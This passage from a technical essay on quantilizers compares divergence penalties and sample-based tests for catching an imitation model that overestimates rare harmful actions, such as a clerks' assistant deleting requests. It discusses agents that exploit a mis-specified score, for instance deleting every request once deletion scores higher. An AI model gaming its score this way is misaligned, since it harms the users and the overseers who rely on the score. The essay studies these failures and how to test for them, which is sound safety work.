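None of this is enough if costs have no upper limit. Suppose the designers know only that the average cost under P is small. If Q makes some action k times too likely, the whole cost could come from that action, and the average under Q would be k times the average under P. So the guarantee must depend on the largest ratio of Q(a) to P(a). If Q(a) ≤ kP(a) for every action, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most k/q times the expected cost under P, and no smaller factor is safe for every cost function. In the one-in-a-million case with q = 0.01, that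 factor is 100,000.

Carey presents Taylor's theorem for any agent that learns from demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most some amount. If there are no hidden benefits, the agent's worst possible loss is that amount times the largest ratio of the agent's probabilities to the demonstrators'. The loss has no limit if the agent ever does something the demonstrators never do. Carey adds that when actions form a continuum, such as the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has probability zero under the demonstrations. The theorem then gives no guarantee for an agent that always picks the single best action, however close that action is to something people do.

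If the designers of the clerks' assistant insisted on using the largest ratio, they would have to reject every neural network, because all of them give some probability to things clerks never do. They would instead have to argue that costs have a ceiling, which is easier for a mishandled invoice than for an agent that controls something important. The bound multiplies E_γ by this ceiling. With a ceiling of $5 million instead of $5,000, an excess of 0.001 could cost $500,000 per claim at q = 0.01.

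### What happens if the optimizer pays the penalty?

The same divergences can measure how far an agent moves from its base. Taylor considered an agent that maximizes its expected score minus a penalty for its Rényi divergence from the base, and observed that the order of the divergence determines the kind of agent that results.

At order infinity, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base's. Once that ratio is fixed at 1/q, the agent does best by giving the highest-scoring actions 1/q times their base probability until the total reaches 1, which is the definition of a quantilizer.

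At order 1 the penalty is KL, and the agent reweights the base exponentially. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. If the penalty has weight β, moving a little probability from one action to another must not improve the total at the optimum. This requires that score(a) − β ln(S(a)/B(a)) be the same for every action, where B is the base, so

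S(a) is proportional to B(a) × e^(score(a)/β).

Orders between 1 and infinity give agents between these two. A quantilizer with a fixed q uses only the ranking of the actions, while exponential reweighting also uses the size of the scores. Suppose deleting a request has probability 0.001 under the base and a score of 1, and everything else scores 0. With β = 0.2, deletions make up 13% of the agent's actions. If the score for a deletion is mistakenly 2, they make up 96%. A 0.1-quantilizer deletes 1% of requests in both cases.

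But that advantage depends on fixing q. If the designers fix the penalty's weight instead, the agent in effect chooses q. With a weight of 0.2 on the logarithm of the largest ratio, the best agent imitates the base when a deletion scores 1 and deletes every request when a deletion scores 2. The change is abrupt because the expected score rises in proportion to the ratio, while the penalty rises only with its logarithm.

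Taylor also described a drawback of the strict cap. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI cannot solve it the way the person does. A model that the AI trains to imitate the person will rarely reach a correct solution, so a quantilizer based on that model will rarely reach one either unless q is very small. An agent with a penalty of finite order may solve the puzzle, but there is little assurance that it will do so the way a person would.

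*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for χ² as the penalty. It studies scores that correlate with what the designers want when the agent behaves like a base policy, but not under optimization. In its traffic simulation, for example, the score is the cars' average speed, and the true aim is a short total commute. The two agree under ordinary human driving, but an agent trained on speed alone does worse on commuting time than the base policy.

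They prove that a χ² penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in the true aim, and that a stronger correlation between the score and the true aim allows a weaker penalty. The inequality behind the event bound makes this plausible. When an agent moves away from its base, the average of any quantity changes by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base. If the correlation is strong, the part of the true aim that the score fails to predict has a small standard deviation, so its average cannot fall much.

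Laidlaw and colleagues applied the penalty to occupancy measures, which record how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. Besides traffic, they tested the penalty on pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language models trained on human feedback. The χ² penalty often led to a better true outcome than the KL penalty, and its results were less sensitive to the penalty's weight.

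The penalty limits how far the optimized agent moves from its base, and the developers can run both the agent and the base. If the base is an imitator, the penalty limits the agent's distance from Q. In the standard example, an agent that always takes actions from A has a χ² divergence of 999 from Q and a KL divergence of 6.9, while both divergences from P are infinite. A χ² penalty would make the excess harder to exploit, but it would not reveal that the excess exists.

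### Coverage concerns the opposite tail

Recent theory has examined large errors in individual probabilities, but mostly where the model's probabilities are too small. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's coverage profile as the chance that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. A low value is good, which matters for best-of-N sampling, where N responses are drawn from the model and the best one is kept. If good responses are more than N times too rare in the model, N draws will probably not include any.

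In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, forward KL kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage also predicted the success of best-of-N sampling better than KL did. This is further evidence that average log loss can fail to reflect errors that matter to an optimizer.

Coverage misses the overestimates in the standard example, even though it suits best-of-N sampling and Jermyn's version of the quantilizer is best-of-N sampling with N = 1/q. Every ordinary action in the example is only 1.001 times as likely under P as under Q, so the coverage profile is zero for any N above 1.001. Chen and colleagues assume a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so any high-scoring response the optimizer finds is correct. A quantilizer's designers worry that the score is wrong, so they also need to know which high-scoring responses the model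 might produce that people never would.

Exchanging P and Q gives the measure they need, the chance that a draw from Q is at least N times too likely. It is 0.001 for every N in the standard example. Chen and colleagues' bound on coverage also works with the roles exchanged, and becomes

chance that Q(a)/P(a) ≥ N ≤ KL(Q‖P)/ln(N/e).

In the one-in-a-million case with N = 1,000, the right side is 0.0059/5.91, or 0.0010, which is exactly the excess. A small reverse KL therefore rules out a large excess. But the limit depends on the logarithm of the overestimation factor, so it is only about twice as strict for a factor of a million as for a factor of a thousand.

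Liu and colleagues call this kind of measure excess relative information. They prefer the hockey-stick divergence, E_γ, because grouping actions can increase excess relative information. Suppose Q gives one action a probability of 0.3 where P gives 0.1, and another 0.5 where P gives 0.25. Q overestimates only the first by a factor of more than 2.2, so excess relative information at that threshold is 0.3. If the developers record both as a single action, Q gives it 0.8 and P gives it 0.35, a ratio of 2.29, and excess relative information rises to 0.8. The hockey-stick divergence at γ = 2.2 falls from 0.08 to 0.03, as one would expect when the records contain less detail.

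Chen and colleagues also prove that, if the true distribution is among the candidate models, training on log loss improves coverage faster than it improves log loss itself, and faster still for larger N. Log loss limits the penalty for overestimates but not for underestimates, so there is no reason to expect the same speedup for overestimates. More training data may still shrink overestimates, but the most extreme ones should not disappear first.

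### The missing probabilities

If reverse KL is more sensitive than log loss, why don't developers simply measure it? With forward KL, the only part they don't know is the entropy floor, which is the same for every model, so they can still tell which of two models is closer to P. Reverse KL is

Σ Q ln Q − Σ Q ln P.

They can estimate the first sum by sampling from Q. The second sum requires P's probabilities and differs between models, so they can't even rank two models without it.

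Distillation avoids the problem because the target is another model. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as having the student write a text and the teacher assign probabilities to the tokens the student chose. *SAKI* (2026) shows that a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, which is the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's. With such a teacher, the developers of the clerks' assistant could draw 3,000 actions from Q and have a 95% chance of including at least one from A, where the teacher would assign a probability far below Q's.

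But the clerks are not a model, so the developers cannot compute the probabilities that reverse KL requires. Chen and colleagues note that coverage and forward KL also cannot in general be estimated without the data distribution's own probabilities, except in distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are available. The developers could use a larger imitator as the teacher, but they would then measure Q's distance from that imitator rather than from the clerks. If both models had learned to delete one request in a thousand, the deletions would add nothing to the reverse KL between them.

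The hockey-stick divergence requires less precision than the others. At γ = 10 it is 0.001 if clerks never take the actions in A and 0.00099 if they take them once in a million requests, so the developers don't need to know which is true. If they had chosen A in advance, 30,000 records with no action from A would be good evidence that clerks take such actions less than once in 10,000 requests. For χ², they would have to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, which takes millions of records.

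But the developers don't know A, and E_γ is a maximum over all sets of actions. To find the right set, they would have to compare Q(a) with P(a) for individual actions drawn from Q. If clerks' letters have an entropy of 300 nats, an ordinary letter has a probability of around 10⁻¹³⁰, and a letter drawn from Q will almost certainly not be in the file. The developers can compute its probability under Q, but no clerk can tell whether its probability under P is 10⁻¹³⁰, 10⁻¹⁴⁰ or zero.

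## What can be tested from samples instead?

The developers cannot look up P's probabilities, but they can draw as many actions from Q as they like and compare them with the clerks' records. Log loss does not use such samples. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that test-set perplexity is computed without any text from the model, so it cannot show how likely people would be to write that text. Among 10,000 draws from Q, about ten lie in A. A useful test has to pick out those ten, preferably without needing a description of A.

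### Training a classifier to tell people from the model

One approach is to train a second model to guess which distribution an action came from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) mixes equal numbers of samples from two distributions, P and Q, trains a classifier on part of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P and Q are identical, no classifier has an expected accuracy above one half. The test therefore has a known baseline, which log loss lacks because its minimum expected value, the entropy of the data distribution, is unknown.

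In the standard example, the best classifier attributes actions in A to the model and everything else to the clerks. It is right about every human action and about one model action in a thousand, so its accuracy is

½ + ½ × 0.001 = 50.05%.

By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, about 6.2 million test actions, half of them human, are needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing this accuracy from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The log-loss test required about 8 million human records. A realistic imitator also makes harmless errors, which affect accuracy much more than the deletions do. For the model that approves too few expense claims, the best classifier reaches 55% accuracy. If that model also deletes one claim in a thousand, accuracy rises to 55.04%.

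Nearly all the noise in the accuracy comes from ordinary actions, which the classifier can label no better than chance. The developers can avoid this noise by counting only the actions that the classifier attributes to the model. If P and Q were identical, each of these actions would be equally likely to have come from either, and the chance that five out of five came from Q would be 1 in 32. If the classifier has learned to recognise A, 6,700 draws from Q and 6,700 human records give an 80% chance of at least five such actions.

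Learning to recognise A is the hard part, because a training set of 10,000 draws from Q contains only about ten actions from A. If all ten delete a request, a classifier may learn the pattern. But if they are ten different kinds of misconduct, each appears only once, as do thousands of ordinary letters that no clerk happened to write in the same words.

The classifier's scores on individual samples are more useful than its accuracy. If C(a) is the probability the classifier gives that action a came from a person, then C(a)/(1 − C(a)) estimates P(a)/Q(a). *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks* (Das, Favaro and colleagues, 2023) calls this ratio the weight of a. A weight of 0.01 means Q makes the action a hundred times too likely. In the standard example, the correct weight is 1.001 for every ordinary action and zero for every action in A.

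Das and colleagues tried this on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. They altered the distribution of the jets' masses in three known ways and trained classifiers on 100,000 altered and 100,000 unaltered jets. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it rates a random real sample as more likely to be real than a random generated one. Pure guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and in the standard example it would be 0.5005. For two of the alterations, the AUC was close to 0.5, but the weights still showed where the distributions differed. The third alteration, which most resembles the excess, used random rescaling and produced far too many heavy jets. These had small weights, so selecting the jets with the smallest weights found the error.

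Trained generators can show the same pattern. *Jet Diffusion versus JetGPT* (2023) reports weights for three models of particle collisions. The vast majority of events had weights near one, but all three models also had a cluster of events with the lowest weights, which the paper calls "a clear failure mode".

Physicists, though, can run the simulator again when they need more reference data, while the company cannot get another decade of clerks' records. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) notes that physics is one of the few fields with samples from a meaningful ground truth, and that for language it is difficult even to define accuracy.

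A classifier's failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that a developer can get a reassuring result by spending too little time on the classifier. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) describes a version of the test that is much more robust to a weak classifier, but in the standard example even a perfect classifier is right only 50.05% of the time. Before relying on the weights, developers can check the classifier's calibration, as Das and colleagues do, and test whether reweighting the model's samples brings them closer to the real ones.

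### Precision and recall

Other tests use distances between samples to estimate precision, the share of a model's output that could have come from the real data, and recall, the share of the real data that the model could have produced. In the version that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019, a neural network first converts each sample into a point, and similar samples should lie close together. Each real point is the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of model points that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real points that fall inside at least one ball constructed the same way around the model points.

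If every action in A fell outside the balls and every ordinary action fell inside one, 1 − precision would equal Q(A), which is what the developers want to know. But the records are sparse, so some ordinary actions also fall outside. If 5% of fresh human actions do, precision is 95% for a perfect imitator and 94.9% for Q. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points, twice the difference.

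Precision is also unaffected by how often the model does something, provided that some record resembles it. If a clerk once deleted a request by accident, other deletions may fall inside the ball around that record. Q could then delete one request in a thousand or one in two without losing any precision. A single odd record can distort precision further because its neighbours are far away, which makes its ball large. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) criticises precision and recall for this sensitivity to outliers and for failing to detect when two distributions are identical. It proposes replacing precision with density, which counts how many balls contain each model point. A lone outlier then matters less, but a point inside many balls can make up for another inside none.

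Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six precision-type and six recall-type measures on simple artificial data, and all twelve failed many of the checks. In one check, only a fifth of the generated distribution overlapped the real one, so precision should have been 0.2, but no measure came close. Developers therefore cannot read 1 − precision as an estimate of Q(A). In another check, the two distributions differed completely in one dimension and agreed in many others. Every measure failed, and Räisä and colleagues suggest that when a measure relies on ordinary distance, the matching dimensions outweigh the one that differs. The record of a deleted request poses the same problem, since it may match an ordinary record in supplier, date, amount and wording and differ in a single field.

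They conclude that no current measure of this kind can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They accept that an imperfect measure can still be useful, for instance for comparing models, and that their artificial data are far simpler than real data. But the developers of the clerks' assistant need an absolute answer, and more complicated data are unlikely to make the measures more reliable.

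### MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues developed the measure MAUVE mainly for long texts. They collected about 5,000 texts by people and 5,000 by a model, and used a language model to convert each text into a point. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort all the points into clusters without regard to who wrote the texts. The fraction of human texts that falls in each cluster gives a coarse version of P, and the fraction of model texts gives a coarse version of Q.

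The next step compares both with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. KL(Q‖R) is large if the model often writes texts that people rarely write, and KL(P‖R) is large if the model leaves out texts that people do write. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

(e^(−c KL(P‖R)), e^(−c KL(Q‖R)))

trace a curve, where c is a fixed scaling factor. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and smaller otherwise.

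MAUVE therefore penalizes overestimates, but only barely when they are small. Even with exact probabilities and no clustering, the excess in the standard example lowers MAUVE by only about (cε)²/2. With c = 5, a common choice, MAUVE falls from 1 to 0.99999. The penalty is proportional to ε², as it is for the Brier score.

Clustering hides more of the excess. Among 5,000 texts from Q, about five come from A. If these five share a cluster with ten human texts and ten ordinary model texts, the model appears to write texts of that kind 1.5 times too often. Even if the five form their own cluster, the estimated ratio is 11 rather than infinite, because Pillutla and colleagues add ½ to every count to allow for kinds of text that a sample misses, which makes the counts 5.5 and 0.5. Merging texts into clusters can never increase a divergence, so coarse clusters can make a model look better than it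 is.

They also tried estimating P(x)/Q(x) from the nearest neighbours of each text x. If x is one of the five texts from A, at least 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours are ordinary texts, and about half of those are human. By this estimate, the model overestimates the probability of x by a factor of about 1.7. When they analyse this method, they add random noise to the points and prove that the noise can only lower the divergence.

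MAUVE does much better at its intended task of ranking models by overall quality. Its rankings of eight combinations of model and sampling method had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's judgements of how human the text seemed, the highest of the automatic measures compared. Pimentel and colleagues credited this to the clustering, but Pillutla and colleagues found that other estimation methods worked nearly as well and that the conversion of texts into points mattered more. For the clerks' assistant, the result would therefore depend on whether the language model places a letter that no clerk would write away from the letters that clerks do write.

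### Scoring the model's samples with a rough estimate of P

Developers can also train a separate, simpler model of human behaviour and use it to score what Q produces. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, built this into the training of a program that forecasts where a car will drive over the next few seconds. The program minimizes

(average of −ln Q(x) over real paths) + β × (average of −ln P̃(x) over paths drawn from Q).

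The first term is log loss. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the program for producing paths that are improbable under P̃, a rough estimate of the human distribution. Rhinehart and colleagues call the sum a symmetrized cross-entropy.

Their main version of P̃ divides the area around the car into a grid and uses a neural network to estimate how likely the car is to be in each cell. They trained it first and then left it unchanged. They kept it simple because a more detailed estimate might give very low probability to legitimate paths missing from the data, and the forecaster would then learn to avoid those paths.

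The table compares three forecasters. The linear one uses only the car's past path, the field one uses a map of the surroundings, and the recurrent one uses both. Each cell gives the result without and then with the second term, and higher is better in both columns.

| Data | Forecaster | Log-density of real paths under Q | Log-density of Q's paths under P̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Linear | 64.0, 61.6 | −144.5, −134.1 |
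| California | Field | 54.6, 53.9 | −142.5, −132.8 |
| California | Recurrent | 70.2, 66.9 | −125.0, −119.0 |
| KITTI | Linear | 62.4, 63.8 | −163.4, −151.1 |
| KITTI | Field | 64.7, 62.8 | −139.2, −126.9 |
| KITTI | Recurrent | 67.7, 65.8 | −131.6, −130.8 |

The paths became more plausible under P̃ in every case, though the last improvement is within the margin of error. Log loss got worse in five of the six cases, so a developer who chose by log loss would have kept the forecaster with the less plausible paths. The last column partly reflects training on the quantity it reports. But in the example pictures, some paths run into obvious obstacles without the second term, and many avoid them with it.

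Suppose a rough model of the expense clerk gives deletion a probability of 10⁻⁹ and is otherwise accurate. An excess of 0.001 in Q's probability of deletion then raises the average of −ln P̃ over Q's samples by 0.02 nats, 20 times as much as it raises log loss. That is still a small change, and such averages can mislead. Pillutla and colleagues generated gibberish with the same average log loss as human text under another language model, by choosing the first 15% of the tokens at random and the rest to match the average. Sorting the samples by −ln P̃ works better. A single deletion scores 20.7 nats and would be near the top of the list, whereas sorting the clerks' records by their loss under Q revealed nothing.

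The rough estimate misses errors it is too simple to represent. In R2P2, P̃ treats the car's position at each moment as independent of the others, so it does not give a path a lower probability for jumping back and forth between two lanes. If clerks approve 70% of invoices and a director's name appears on 1% of entries, a similar estimate might multiply these rates and give an approval under a director's name a probability of 0.7%, although no clerk ever does this. A more detailed P̃ could represent such combinations, but if the developers trained it on the same records by log loss, it might overestimate the same rare actions as Q.

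Some later work on driving used only the first term. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) trained R2P2 on log loss to forecast pedestrians' movements. The car's planner sampled five paths for each pedestrian and reacted to the one that came closest to its own route. If such a forecaster wrongly gave a 1% probability to a pedestrian stepping into the road, at least one of the five paths would enter the road about 5% of the time.

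### Choosing the actions in advance

If the developers can name a class of actions before they look at the records, they only need to count. Suppose that none of n independent human actions belongs to the class. If the class had probability p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which is 5% when np = ln 20 ≈ 3. With 95% confidence, then, the probability that people take such an action is at most about

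3/n.

If 10,000 records contain no deletions, clerks delete at most three requests in 10,000. The developers can find Q's deletion rate from its probabilities or by counting deletions in its samples. Q deletes ten in 10,000, so it overestimates deletions by a factor of at least three. To show that it overestimates them by a factor of k, the developers need about 3,000k records, or 3 million for a factor of a thousand. The number of records also limits what can be guaranteed about a quantilizer. With q = 0.01, the limit of 0.0003 allows deletions to make up to 3% of its actions, even if its base were P itself.

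Only records in which the clerk could have taken the action count towards n. If one request in 100 offers a chance to misuse a director's name, 10,000 records contain 100 such chances, and the limit for those occasions is 3%.

Checking 100 classes instead of one raises the limit only from 3/n to 7.6/n. With 95% confidence, the 7.6/n limit holds at once for all the classes that never occur in the records, because 100 × e^(−7.6) is 0.05. The main difficulty is thinking of the right classes, and samples from Q can help. The developers could train a classifier on half of the records, read the model actions with the smallest weights, and describe what these have in common. They could then count how often clerks do the same thing in the other half. The 3/n limit still holds because those records were not used to choose the class.

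### Testing after selection

The developers can also look for actions from A by running the quantilizer on copies of old requests and reading the actions it chooses. They would have to read about 3,000 draws directly from Q to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one action from A. If the score favours A, they would see one much sooner with a quantilizer. The table uses Jermyn's version, which returns the best of 1/q draws.

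| q | Draws from Q | Actions to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3 |

The computer does as much sampling as before, but people have to read far less. If the developers read 300 actions at q = 0.001 and find none in A, the share in A is at most about 1% at that setting, so Q puts at most 0.00001 on actions from A that outscore everything legitimate. To establish this from Q directly, they would have to read 300,000 samples. If they then run the assistant at q = 0.01, at most about 0.1% of its actions will come from that part of A, so it makes sense to test with a smaller q than the one planned for use.

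Cohen and colleagues found their silent teacher in this way.

This test reveals only what the tested score favours. If the company later rewards the assistant for early payment instead of closed requests, payments to unverified accounts may replace deletions. Each new score and each new kind of request therefore needs a new test. Legitimate actions with equally high scores also dilute A. In the earlier example of duplicate requests, the developers would have to read roughly 32 actions, however small q is.

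Someone must also establish that people would not do what the quantilizer did. Its actions are unusual by design, and a very efficient clerk may do some of them once a year. Experienced clerks can judge the samples, and rare-event simulation can supply more of them, but neither measures how often such actions occur under P. Cohen and colleagues could only argue from plausibility. The developers in the clerk example can do better if they can define a class of actions that includes the suspicious one and count how often it occurs in records they have not yet used.

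| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | Samples from both sides, in the millions for an excess of 0.001 | Common differences of any kind | A small excess among ordinary errors |
| Classifier scores on single samples | Enough examples of A in training to learn the pattern | Particular actions that Q makes too likely | Misconduct that is too rare or too varied to learn |
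| Precision | Distances that separate A from ordinary actions | Samples unlike any human record | Overestimates of anything that resembles a record |
| MAUVE | Thousands of texts and a suitable language model | Broad differences in the kinds of text | An excess much smaller than a cluster |
| Scores under a rough estimate of P | A separate model of human behaviour | Single samples that this model finds very improbable | Forbidden combinations of ordinary parts, and errors both models share |
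| Frequency comparison | A class of actions fixed in advance, and 3,000k records to show a factor of k at ε = 0.001 | Overestimates of that class | Everything outside the class |
| Reading actions after selection | The score, realistic requests and someone to judge the actions | Excess that the score favours, even if it is very small | Excess that only another score or another kind of request would bring out |
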